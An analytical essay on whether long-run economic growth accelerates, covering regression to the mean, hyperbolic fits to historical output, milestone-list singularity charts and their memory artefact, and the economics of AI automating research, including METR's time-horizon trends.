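Data on individual countries since 1950 are far better, and they show that growth rates regress strongly to the mean. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) compared growth in income per person across decades in up to 142 countries.

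| Decades compared | Correlation between growth rates |
|---|---|
| Adjacent | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade in between | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Two decades in between | −0.02 to 0.15 |

Growth in one decade explained only 6 to 13 percent of the differences in growth between countries in the next. A country that grew one percentage point faster than the others in one decade typically grew 0.2 to 0.4 points faster in the following decade.

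Measurement error probably doesn't explain these low correlations. Adjacent decades share a boundary year, so an error in that year's figure would lower the correlation between their growth rates. Decades further apart have no year in common, so their correlation should be higher if such errors were the cause, but it is lower. Pritchett and Summers also calculated each growth rate from all the years in the decade, which reduces the effect of an error in any one year.

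They applied their results to China, where income per person grew by 9.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2010. One of their equations predicted growth of 5.0 percent a year for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3 percent for the decade after that. They expected growth to slow mainly because rapid growth usually does, and were less confident about when it would slow or what would cause it.

Whether fast-growing countries slow down has a large effect on world growth. If China and India kept growing at their rates of the 2000s and everyone else grew by 2 percent a year, world growth would be 3.5 percent a year in the first decade and about 4.5 percent in the second. It would rise even though no country had sped up, because the two fast economies would make up a growing share of the total. With the usual regression to the mean, world growth would be 2.5 percent and then 2.3 percent. Hanson's growth modes depend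 on the same arithmetic, since they require a sector that keeps growing quickly until it dominates. Such long runs of fast growth have been rare among countries since 1950.

Slow growth tends to end sooner than fast growth. When Pritchett and Summers analyzed the two separately, leaving out China and India, countries growing faster than average kept 44 percent of their lead on average, while those growing more slowly kept only about 7 percent of their shortfall. These figures don't show that world growth will recover, because they describe countries returning to the average of other countries, which could itself rise, fall or stay the same.

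The richest countries seem to be an exception, since their growth has been steady for a very long time. Denmark's income per person was growing by 1.9 percent a year before and during the early part of the First World War. Extrapolating that rate for 94 years gives $23,212 for 2010, in 1990 dollars, and the actual figure was $23,513. Pritchett and Summers reply that Denmark was already growing at close to the world average, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave the same forecast. Choosing an example from today's richest countries also introduces some selection, because countries that stopped growing steadily are no longer among them. Argentina, for example, was about as rich as France or Germany in 1890.

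### Faster growth or fewer bad years

Long-run growth can rise even if economies don't grow any faster in good years. Average growth depends on four numbers:

average growth = (share of growing years × growth in those years) − (share of shrinking years × shrinkage in those years)

An imaginary economy that grows by 4 percent in half of all years and shrinks by 4 percent in the other half has average growth of zero. Another grows by only 3 percent in good years, but 85 percent of its years are good, and it shrinks by 2 percent in the rest. Its average growth is 2.55 − 0.30 = 2.25 percent.

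Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance*, argue that history has mostly followed this pattern. Using annual data from the thirteenth century onward, they find that long-run performance improved mainly because economies shrank less often and less severely. They also find that growth in the years when economies grew has typically fallen as overall performance improved. Their 2025 version of the study keeps the main conclusion.

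If they are right, medieval economies often grew quickly and then lost what they had gained. Average growth can rise because economies shrink less, but only until they stop shrinking altogether. In the example, the second economy could raise its average from 2.25 to 3 percent by avoiding every bad year, but going beyond 3 percent would require faster growth in good years. An acceleration that came mostly from fewer bad years should therefore fade, which fits the view that the acceleration has ended.

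However, some of this pattern may come from errors in the data. If an economy doesn't grow at all and its yearly figures contain random errors, it will appear to grow in about half of the years and shrink in the other half. This false growth and shrinkage both get smaller as records improve. Such errors hardly affect average growth over centuries, so the long-run improvement is real, but they may exaggerate how much of it came from avoiding bad years. The finding also concerns income per person in individual countries, whereas most fitted curves describe total world output or population.

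### Short swings in yearly output figures

Trend reversion also affects the fitted curves. Roodman's estimate of B falls by more than 0.1 when he uses yearly figures after 1950 instead of one per decade, and he suspects short booms and slumps are the reason.

If world output follows a 4 percent growth trend but is 1 percent above that trend every second year, growth alternates between about 5 and 3 percent, and each slow year follows a year of unusually high output. Roodman's model takes the size of the economy as the cause of its growth, so fitting it to these yearly figures makes growth appear to slow as the economy gets larger. Yearly figures exist only for recent decades, when the economy was already large, so the error mostly lowers B rather than changing the model's other parameters. Over ten years the swings nearly cancel, and average growth is between 3.9 and 4.1 percent whichever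 year the decade begins.

But these swings may not account for the whole difference. Growth has also slowed over several decades since 1960, which short booms and slumps cannot explain. Yearly figures include many more observations from that slowdown, which the model doesn't describe well. Dropping most of them removes the short swings but also reduces the slowdown's influence on the fit, and either effect could explain the increase in B.

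### Which trend growth would return to

The single-curve view implies that growth since the 1960s has been below trend and may recover. If the acceleration has instead ended, the slowdown is a return to normal after an exceptional period in the middle of the twentieth century, when population growth peaked and many countries were catching up with the frontier. Garfinkel's single transition also allows for steady growth after industrialization, although in Hanson's preferred version growth is still rising toward 11 percent.

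The table shows what growth would be if it reverted to each trend at the same rate. It starts from average growth of 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019 and assumes that 30 percent of any gap between growth and the trend carries over to the next decade. Pritchett and Summers found a similar figure for countries, but nobody has shown that it applies to the whole world, so these are illustrations, not forecasts.

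| Trend | Trend growth | Growth in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's curve with B = 0.55, as of 2019 | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Hanson's preferred version, as of 2020 | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Steady frontier growth and slow population growth | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Average since 10,000 BCE | 0.09% | 1.2% |

Growth speeds up in the first two rows and slows down in the others, even though every row has the same starting point and strength of reversion. Evidence that growth returns to a trend therefore cannot show which of these trends is right.

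The record since 1960 counts against a quick return to an accelerating curve. If only 30 percent of a gap survived each decade, less than a thousandth would be left after six decades, but the shortfall has grown. If shocks were independent, as Roodman's model assumes, the steady fall in the ranks of its seven observations from 1960 to 2019 would occur only once in 5,040 times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than those odds imply, because people noticed the pattern before anyone calculated them.

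A full return to some of the earlier curves is no longer possible in practice. A smooth curve with the B and the date that Roodman obtained from data ending in 2000 would put output in 2026 at about 21 times its 2000 level. Actual output had only doubled by 2019, so the world economy would have had to grow tenfold in the next seven years to return to that curve by 2026.

A defender of the single curve can still argue that growth will return to it very slowly. If growth took a century to close half of any gap from the curve, almost two-thirds of a gap that opened in 1960 would remain today, and new shocks could easily hide the narrowing. Sixty-odd years of data cannot distinguish such a slow return from a permanent change.

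Researchers solved a similar problem for interest rates by using a longer record, but that would help less with output. A unit-root test requires the researcher to choose the shape of the trend in advance, and Rogoff and colleagues note that leaving a real trend out of the test generally makes shocks look permanent when they are not. For output, whether the researcher chose a steady, stepped or accelerating trend would largely determine which years count as departures.

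## Acceleration charts built from lists of milestones

Some arguments for acceleration use lists of events instead of the doubtful figures for ancient population and output. A typical list runs from the origin of life through stone tools, farming and printing to the computer, and its events get closer together towards the present. If the gaps keep shrinking in the same way, they reach zero at a finite date. The conclusions we can draw about history from this pattern depend on how people chose the events.

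### Who made the lists and what they plotted

The best-known charts are in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Each dot is an event. The horizontal axis shows how long ago it happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The dots lie close to a straight line from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet. Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045, though he didn't calculate that date from the charts.

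For one chart, Kurzweil used a list by Theodore Modis, a physicist and futurist. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, drew on 13 sets of milestones from scientific sources. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that Modis assumed all milestones were equally important and defined the complexity of each as its importance divided by the time to the next one. Because importance is constant, "complexity" here is only the inverse of the gap between milestones. Modis preferred an S-shaped logistic curve to an exponential one and concluded that change had already reached its maximum speed, the opposite of Kurzweil's forecast from the same list.

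The Moscow physicist Alexander Panov listed 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the number of events per year (1 divided by the number of years between consecutive events) against the date. He first presented his results in November 2003, and his calculation put the singularity in 2004.

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run social change at HSE University in Moscow, fitted the same type of curve to both lists in a re-analysis first published in 2018. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, gives these results, with t as the calendar year:

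Modis's list: events per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

Panov's list: events per year = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

Both curves are almost exactly hyperbolas, although Kurzweil called the pattern exponential. The constant of about 2 means that the time left before the singularity roughly halves from one event to the next. Both fits have an R² of 0.999, so each curve accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the rate.

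### How equal space produces a straight line

A chronicler's list of milestones can show acceleration even if history did not accelerate. For example, one chronicler writing in 1500 and another in 2000 could each choose events from about 10, 30, 100 and 300 years before their own time, and so on, giving two entries to each tenfold stretch of the past.

| Years before writing | Written in 2000 | Written in 1500 | Years to next event |
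|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8000 BCE | 8500 BCE | 7,000 |
| 3,000 | 1000 BCE | 1500 BCE | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1000 | 500 | 700 |
| 300 | 1700 | 1200 | 200 |
| 100 | 1900 | 1400 | 70 |
| 30 | 1970 | 1470 | 20 |
| 10 | 1990 | 1490 | – |

(Invented dates.)

Every gap is about two-thirds of the event's age. In general, if each event is r times as old as the next,

gap = age × (1 − 1/r)

log(gap) = log(age) + log(1 − 1/r)

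The last term is constant, so the graph is a straight line with a slope of 1 whatever happened in history. A different r only moves the line up or down. Dividing 1 by the gap gives

events per year = (r / (r − 1)) / age

This is Korotayev's equation, with the singularity at the date of writing. The two chroniclers get identical graphs, but one concludes that history is accelerating towards infinity in 2000, and the other in 1500. The chronicler of 1500 lists four events between 1200 and 1490, where the chronicler of 2000 lists none.

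The high R² does not help to distinguish real acceleration from this artefact, because the invented dates also give an R² above 0.999. The real lists cover about nine powers of ten, which hides large errors, as on Roodman's graph of years until 2050. Even if the gaps typically missed the line by a factor of two, R² would be about 0.99.

The real lists are spaced much like the invented one. In Modis's list, each tenfold stretch from 10 years to 10 billion years ago contains two to four events. In Panov's, each stretch from 100 years to 10 billion years ago contains two or three. But a real hyperbolic acceleration that ended around now would produce the same spacing, so these counts can't show which explanation is right. A fair test needs lists that people made in 1500. Cutting off a modern list at that date doesn't help, because its compiler chose the older events from a modern point of view.

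### Schmidhuber's suggestion about memory

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this problem about his own list. Schmidhuber (2006), in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, counted back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans began to spread from Africa 2^9 lifetimes, or about 41,000 years, before 2040. The time left until 2040 halves with each later milestone. These milestones include the bow and arrow, farming, writing and ancient Greece, and end with the personal computer and the Web, half a lifetime before 2040. He allowed an error of little more than 10 percent in each date.

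He then gave reasons to distrust the list. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the singularity, so he might have picked patterns that put it within his lifetime. He added that Kurzweil's historians were all contemporary and could share a similar bias. A historian in 1525 might have noticed that Western printing began around 1444, that Europeans reached America 48 years later, and that the Reformation came 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, to 12, 6, 3 years and so on, there would be infinitely many great events by about 1540.

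Schmidhuber suggested that such lists may reflect how people allot memory to the past. Individuals and history books may give the same amount of space to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they are. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as those from four to eight lifetimes ago, and only a few "important" ones would be kept. This would also explain why people in every age have predicted that the end is near.

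He offered this as a question and did not measure the space in any history books. The historian Henry Adams provides one real, earlier example. In 1909, according to Korotayev, Adams calculated a singularity date of 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. The first date is close to when he was writing, as we would expect from the artefact, but the second is not.

### Combining independent lists

Korotayev also objected to many of the lists' descriptions, choices and dates. He took the lists seriously only after finding that two independent ones, by Modis and Panov, gave almost the same equation. Modis and Panov told him that neither had known of the other's work, and their original lists have no source in common. Modis used only Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists.

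This rules out copying, but not a shared tendency to give more space to recent times, which would give two people the same curve even if they read different books. Both analyses also date from shortly after 2000, so if the curve is an artefact of that tendency, their singularity dates should be similar.

Modis and Panov agree closely on the spacing of events but much less on the events themselves, which makes this explanation more plausible. Modis has 27 events in the version Korotayev used, and Panov has 20. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten events and Panov seven, and few match. If these were objectively the largest changes in Earth's history, two careful compilers should have agreed on more of them.

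Kurzweil also combined about 15 lists in one chart, which reduces the influence of any one compiler's taste. But many of the lists came from sources that Modis had already used, and combining lists cannot remove a bias that all the compilers share.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

A stronger defence would be to decide what counts as a milestone before looking at the dates. None of the four compilers did this strictly. Modis required milestones to be equally important, but he had no way of measuring importance, and he grouped events very differently from one period to another. One of his milestones, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion with the first trees, reptiles, insects and amphibians. Yet he separates radio and the airplane from the transistor and nuclear energy, which he places only 50 years later. Dividing the older milestone into several would have changed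 the line.

Panov came closer to using fixed criteria. Many of his events are the starts of periods that geologists and archaeologists had named for their own purposes, so he was less free to adjust the dates. But specialists may divide recent time more finely because more evidence survives from it. In Panov's dates, the Paleozoic era lasted about 315 million years, the Mesozoic about 170 million, and the Cenozoic has lasted 66 million so far.

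Patents are a rare case in which an office judges each invention by a rule when it is submitted. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) found in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* that the number of US patents since 1800 grew exponentially, faster before about 1860 than afterwards, so this record has no singularity. This doesn't disprove the milestone curves, because a patent is a much smaller event than the invention of writing and two centuries is a short period. But it shows that a count of inventions need not follow a hyperbola when the criterion for counting them is fixed.

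### Singularity dates after the date of compilation

If the pattern comes only from memory, the singularity should fall on the date when the list was compiled. Korotayev's dates of 2029 and 2027 are more than 20 years later, which seems to count against this explanation, but they depend heavily on how the curve is fitted.

| List | Fitted by | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| Modis's | Korotayev | 2029 |
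| Modis's | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 ± 18 |
| Panov's | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov's | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov's | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 ± 3 |

Panov's own date came only a year after he presented his list. With the same events, Korotayev's method puts the singularity 23 years later.

The date of 2058 also seems to include a simple error. Bellina and colleagues count Modis's dates back from 2020, but Modis counted from 2000. The milestone for DNA and the transistor therefore falls in 1970 instead of 1950. Their method starts from the last gap in the list and uses the other gaps to estimate how fast the gaps shrink, β:

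singularity date = start of last gap + (length of last gap / β)

For Modis's list, the last gap is 45 years and β is 0.513. Starting from 1950, these values put the singularity in 2038. If the last milestone (the Internet and the human genome) were dated five years earlier, the singularity would come about ten years earlier. Bellina and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends strongly on where the data end and that a reliable date is almost impossible to estimate.

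The older events provide almost no information about the singularity date. If Korotayev's constant of 2.054 is correct, each gap in Modis's list implies a singularity at the date of the event before it plus 2.054 times the length of the gap. The gap after the invention of agriculture implies a date of about 3500, the one after Greek democracy about 1600, and the one after the Renaissance about 2100. A difference of 29 years is negligible for events thousands or billions of years ago, so the last few gaps largely determine the result.

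Compilers may also hesitate to call recent events milestones. The last four milestones in Modis's list date from 225, 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000. If the ages had kept halving, he would also have listed events from about 25 and 12 years before. With an extra milestone in 1975, the gap after 1950 would imply a singularity in 2001 instead of 2042. Leaving out recent events makes the fitted date later than the date of compilation, even if the pattern is an artefact of memory. Korotayev's dates are evidence against the simplest version of the artefact, in which the chronicler follows the rule exactly, but hardly against one in which the chronicler is cautious about recent events.

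### A mechanism for real acceleration

Bellina and colleagues do not test whether the lists reflect memory. They offer a process that could produce real acceleration, in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Suppose that there are M elements and that any group of them can combine, but each additional element in a group multiplies the chance of success by α, a number between 0 and 1. Adding up all the possible groups gives

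new elements per year ≈ ν × (1 + α)^M

where ν sets the timescale. Each new element multiplies the rate by 1 + α, and this makes the rate follow a hyperbola. They estimate α at 0.67 for Modis's list and 0.84 for Panov's, and suggest that the similar values point to a similar underlying process.

But they estimated α from the lists, so the values can't confirm that the lists reflect real events. Fitting the invented dates in the earlier table the same way would give an α of about 1. Taken literally, the model also implies that the formation of the Milky Way combined with the first flowering plants to produce later milestones.

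Their comparison with population is more useful. Korotayev took the milestone equation's similarity to the 1960 population equation as further evidence of a common pattern, though he considered the nearly identical dates largely a coincidence. Bellina and colleagues reply that the 1960 equation describes the number of people, while the milestone equation describes how many events happen per year. The total number of milestones grows only logarithmically, reaching 27 after ten billion years. The two curves look alike only because one graph shows a total and the other a rate.

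Bellina and colleagues also argue that the singularity disappears if time moves in steps instead of continuously. This is true if the steps have a fixed length, such as a year. But in their forecast, each step lasts until the next milestone, and the steps get shorter. The gaps are 45, 30 and 20 years, which puts the next two milestones in 2045 and 2065, the second of them after their singularity date of 2058. If each gap continues to be about a third shorter than the last, infinitely many milestones occur by about 2103, so the steps only delay the singularity. Bellina and colleagues do warn that forecasts so far ahead would need new data.

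### Milestones since the lists were made

Later events could test the forecasts, but someone has to decide which events count as milestones. Modis (2012) calculated that exponential change implied more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, he reported seeing none of the milestones that the exponential trend had predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018. His logistic curve predicted the next milestone around 2033.

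In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted AI as the latest milestone, comparable to the Internet, and expected the next around 2050 to 2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) suggests that the rapid rise in novelty may soon begin to slow. Korotayev believes a slowdown began decades before his singularity dates.

The missing milestones are evidence against continued acceleration, but either a real slowdown or the memory artefact could explain them. Lists made in 2050 could help to distinguish the two. If the pattern comes from memory, events on the new lists will cluster towards 2050, and the compilers will have merged or dropped some of the milestones that seemed important in 2000.

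## What the long record can add to a forecast

One curve that fits ten thousand years of output fairly well becomes infinite around 2047. That projection can't be right, but the fit may still help in estimating how likely large changes are. Most people who have worked on curves like this treat them as one piece of evidence among several, and they disagree about how much weight to give them.

### Combining an outside and an inside view

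Going by the plans, a builder may expect to finish a house in ten months, although the last twenty houses like it took fifteen on average. The forecast from the plans is an inside view, and one from the record of similar cases is an outside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast better when they use both. Roodman offers his curve as an outside view to weigh against the usual expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less.

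The outside view works best when there are many similar cases. There is only one world economy, so a forecaster has to decide which past periods resemble the coming century. Roodman warned Garfinkel not to take the distinction between inside and outside views too seriously, since Hanson's growth modes and the growth patterns of bacteria are outside views too. Two centuries of steady American growth are also a historical record, although Roodman counts them as part of the inside view.

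One way to combine the two views is to give each a weight. If w is the weight on the accelerating curve, then

chance of an outcome = w × (its chance on the curve) + (1 − w) × (its chance under steady growth)

Suppose that under steady growth, the average rate from 2019 to 2100 is most likely 2.5 percent a year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Output in 2100 is then most likely about 7.4 times its 2019 level. The chance that it reaches 100 times that level is about 1 in 2,500, because growth would have to average at least 5.85 percent a year. On Roodman's curve, output is almost certain to pass 100 times its 2019 level by 2100.

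| Weight on the curve | Chance of output above 100 times its 2019 level | Median output in 2100 (2019 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 7.4 |
| 1% | 1% | 7.5 |
| 5% | 5% | 7.8 |
| 20% | 20% | 9.5 |
| 40% | 40% | 15.8 |

Giving the curve a weight of 5 percent makes very high output about 125 times as likely but raises the median by only about 5 percent. Someone planning for the most likely future can nearly ignore the curve at that weight, but it matters to anyone worried about extreme outcomes.

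The average is much less useful than the median here because it depends almost entirely on the ceiling assumed for output. Roodman has pointed out that even a tiny weight on his model makes expected future output infinite, but that infinity comes entirely from the part of the model that nobody believes. If output on the curve instead stops at 1,000 times its 2019 level, a 5 percent weight on the model gives an average of about 60 times that level, and raising the ceiling to 10,000 times gives an average of about 510 times that level.

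Roodman's fit leaves a chance of about 1 in 10^69 of no explosion. But with 95 percent weight on steady growth, as in this calculation, the chance of no explosion by 2100 is about 95 percent, so doubt about the equation matters far more than anything calculated within it.

The 5 percent does not come from the fit, and it should change with new data. If growth over the next decade is five times as likely under steady growth as under the curve, a weight of 5 percent falls to about 1 percent. The shortfall since 1960 is already evidence of this kind against Roodman's particular equation. So a forecaster who still gives acceleration 5 percent should assign most of it to some new cause of faster growth and little to a return to the old curve.

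### How much the dispute about history matters

Roodman concludes that the world economy is unstable, so a forecaster should allow for outcomes far above and far below the central forecast. He lists climate change, nuclear winter and an engineered pandemic as downside risks. On the upside, he writes in a less technical account that earlier slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, so the present one may end too.

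The fitted model supports only half of this conclusion. An economy in that model either explodes or decays, so if the chance of no explosion is 1 in 10^69, the chance of collapse is also practically zero. Roodman bases his case for a possible collapse on a separate simulation, in which growth uses up natural resources, and on general knowledge of the dangers. Both are reasonable grounds, but neither comes from fitting the long record.

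Christiano's "maybe, maybe not" is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on an equation. He ties the chance of another acceleration to doublings of output. At the growth rate of 2000 to 2019, output would double a little over four times in 80 years. If each doubling brought a 10 percent chance, to pick an illustrative figure, the chance of an acceleration in that time would be about 36 percent. If growth slowed to 2.5 percent a year, the chance would fall to about 26 percent. Output doubled fewer than two times between the years 1 and 1500, so by the same rule a medieval forecaster would have been right to expect very little change within a lifetime.

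Christiano mainly uses the long record to reject the argument that a transformation this century is very unlikely because most centuries don't have one. He says he then looks at what is happening in technology. He told Garfinkel that his forecast would not clearly change even if he lost every point of their dispute about history.

Garfinkel sees less reason to expect explosive growth. If the industrial revolution happened because particular barriers fell, the ancient record is of little use in predicting whether another barrier is about to fall. Christiano objected that this leaves a forecaster more ignorant but doesn't make rapid growth less likely. Garfinkel agreed that his account implies more ignorance, but replied that ignorance may be the correct position. The practical difference between them is fairly small, because Garfinkel's account removes a reason to expect explosive growth but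 gives no strong reason to rule it out.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, relies more on the history in arguing that this may be the most important century. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, he considers how that argument would change if better data ruled out gradual acceleration. He would have to give up Roodman's extrapolation, but he thinks a replacement based on separate growth modes would probably still show a good chance of explosive growth. He concedes that growth modes may not follow a regular pattern.

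Karnofsky also uses the history to answer people who demand extraordinary evidence for any break with constant growth. Either version of the past supports this answer, because growth wasn't constant in either. His main reason for expecting faster growth is economic theory about automation. That reason would remain if the historical fit failed, although he says the overall case would be somewhat weaker.

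The note covers the possibility that growth rose in steps, but barely addresses the possibility that it accelerated for millennia and then stopped accelerating because people had fewer children. In that case, confirming the old acceleration wouldn't show that it will resume. That would take evidence of something that replaces the feedback lost when birth rates fell.

### Machines as the missing researchers

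If machines could do the work of researchers, higher output could again fund more research, and the feedback in Kremer's theory would no longer depend on births.

Jones's formula shows how large the effect could be. In the long run, technology grows at n/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If each chip could replace a fixed number of researchers, n would be about 1.19. Even with φ at −2.1, the value that American research data imply, technology would eventually grow by nearly half every year. This assumes that machines can do every part of research and that chip production keeps growing at its present pace. Both assumptions are doubtful, but the calculation shows why falling research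 productivity doesn't rule out faster growth.

Tom Davidson made an early, detailed version of this case in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. According to the summary in Cold Takes, most growth models imply explosive growth if machines fully automate both research and the production of goods. Growth would begin to speed up earlier if automation advanced faster than it has in the past. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would also be enough, which is a stronger claim.

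In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for and against explosive growth. They found it plausible if AI could replace human labor broadly, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. Their main uncertainties included regulation, physical bottlenecks in production and the speed of automation.

All of this is about a future with far more capable machines than existed when these reports were published. By 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, so economists could ask whether the feedback had started.

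### Whether AI research feeds back strongly enough

Cunningham and colleagues study the narrowest version of the loop, in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI systems. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even when the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Lead author Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

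Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. A higher A makes further progress easier or harder, as φ did in Jones's model. It also produces more capable systems, which then help with research. Progress accelerates by itself if

φ + (effect of capabilities on research) × (effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

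Each effect is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1 percent. Without help from AI, the condition is φ > 1, which fails in every industry where economists have measured φ. AI adds the second term, which can be large enough for the condition to hold even when φ is below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. They estimate that tripling A adds about 7 points, and that tripling research effort allows A to roughly triple. The loop therefore sustains itself if 7 more points are enough to triple research effort, or about 15 percent more effort per point.

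They then compare this with what AI developers report. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the score of Anthropic's public models rose by 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point. At this rate, a 7-point rise multiplies research effort by about 1.9 instead of 3, so the next round of progress is smaller and the acceleration fades. To pass the threshold, productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

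The comparison is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But they also think each point now adds more to research than it used to, so an average over the whole period may understate the current effect.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on research effort and efficiency growing at the same rate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates for three areas of AI research in which efficiency grows 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast as effort. If those estimates apply here, the threshold falls to between 8 and 13 percent per point, and a gain of 9 percent could be just enough to reach it. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work for AI companies, still conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold,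 though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

Their forecast for full automation is much more dramatic. If the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Like Roodman's date, this forecast extends an equation far beyond the data, in this case into a period without human researchers.

A fast pace alone cannot show whether AI progress has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that progress can be rapid without feeding on itself, and can start feeding on itself before it visibly speeds up. Rising difficulty can also end a period of self-feeding progress. Ancient growth presents the same problem, because a single jump and a lasting feedback both leave a record of faster growth.

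### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Research and production involve many steps, and the slowest can limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and machines can take over 90 days of that work. If machines work ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days. If they work a hundred times as fast, it takes about 11. However fast the machines become, people still need ten days for the rest, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast.

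Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to automation in 2017. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports their finding that AI could in principle lead to infinite growth, but that sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded. The same survey describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In the 100-day example, the ten human days would have to keep shrinking. How fast they will shrink is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

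AI research has its own bottlenecks. Developers have to test ideas in experiments, which use computing power. If experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems, Chan and colleagues write, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion. A large training run can also take three months or more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that an explosion requires AI systems to become more efficient as well as smarter, because efficiency lets the same chips run more automated researchers, much as births once supplied more human ones.

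Cunningham and colleagues describe how a feedback loop could start and then stall. If AI improves one necessary part of the software but not another, the unimproved part soon uses most of the computing power, and further gains elsewhere hardly matter. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum speed can get at most twice as fast. The result would be a growth spurt, which would look like another step in a long record.

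An acceleration in AI might also do little for world output. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration will probably come first in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. But much of the economy is physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works out conditions under which essential physical tasks keep a role for human labor, either because automating them remains expensive or because no amount of computing can do it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that sectors with slow productivity growth make up a growing share of measured output, so factories and power plants could multiply much faster than GDP.

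The limits include money and politics. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If progress depends on more computing power, delays like these slow the feedback directly.

Energy sets a more distant limit. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries several thousand times as much power as people now use, so energy wouldn't prevent output from growing 100-fold, but a million-fold increase would be very hard unless people got far more value from each unit of energy. Physical limits therefore rule out infinite growth but are only a weak objection to a few decades of very fast growth.

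The start of such growth would show up late in world output figures. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. When it makes up 1 percent of output, it adds about half a percentage point to yearly growth, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. Once it makes up 10 percent, it adds about 5 points. Forecasters therefore look for acceleration in measures of AI itself.

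### The choice of period in measures of AI

METR's time horizon is one of the most widely used of these measures. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR (2026) revised the series in January with a larger set of tasks. The time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days if the fit starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024.

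| Data from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to go from 5 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.2 years |

(The last column takes a working month as 167 hours.)

The three trends use the same series and end at the same point, but the fastest would lead to a time horizon more than 20 times as long as the slowest after two years. As with world output, later starting dates might give faster growth because progress is accelerating, or because it jumped once, as it could after a one-time increase in some kind of training.

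Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, looked at single years and got different figures. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he used the older set of tasks and put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He read this as progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not a break from it.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, relied mostly on the long trend, which implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast looked much too low within two months. The best system measured in January had a time horizon of about five hours, and its next version, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12.

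Even the 89-day trend implied only about nine hours by then. But the 95 percent interval for the new estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one measurement was compatible with all three trends. METR had few tasks long enough to test the system properly.

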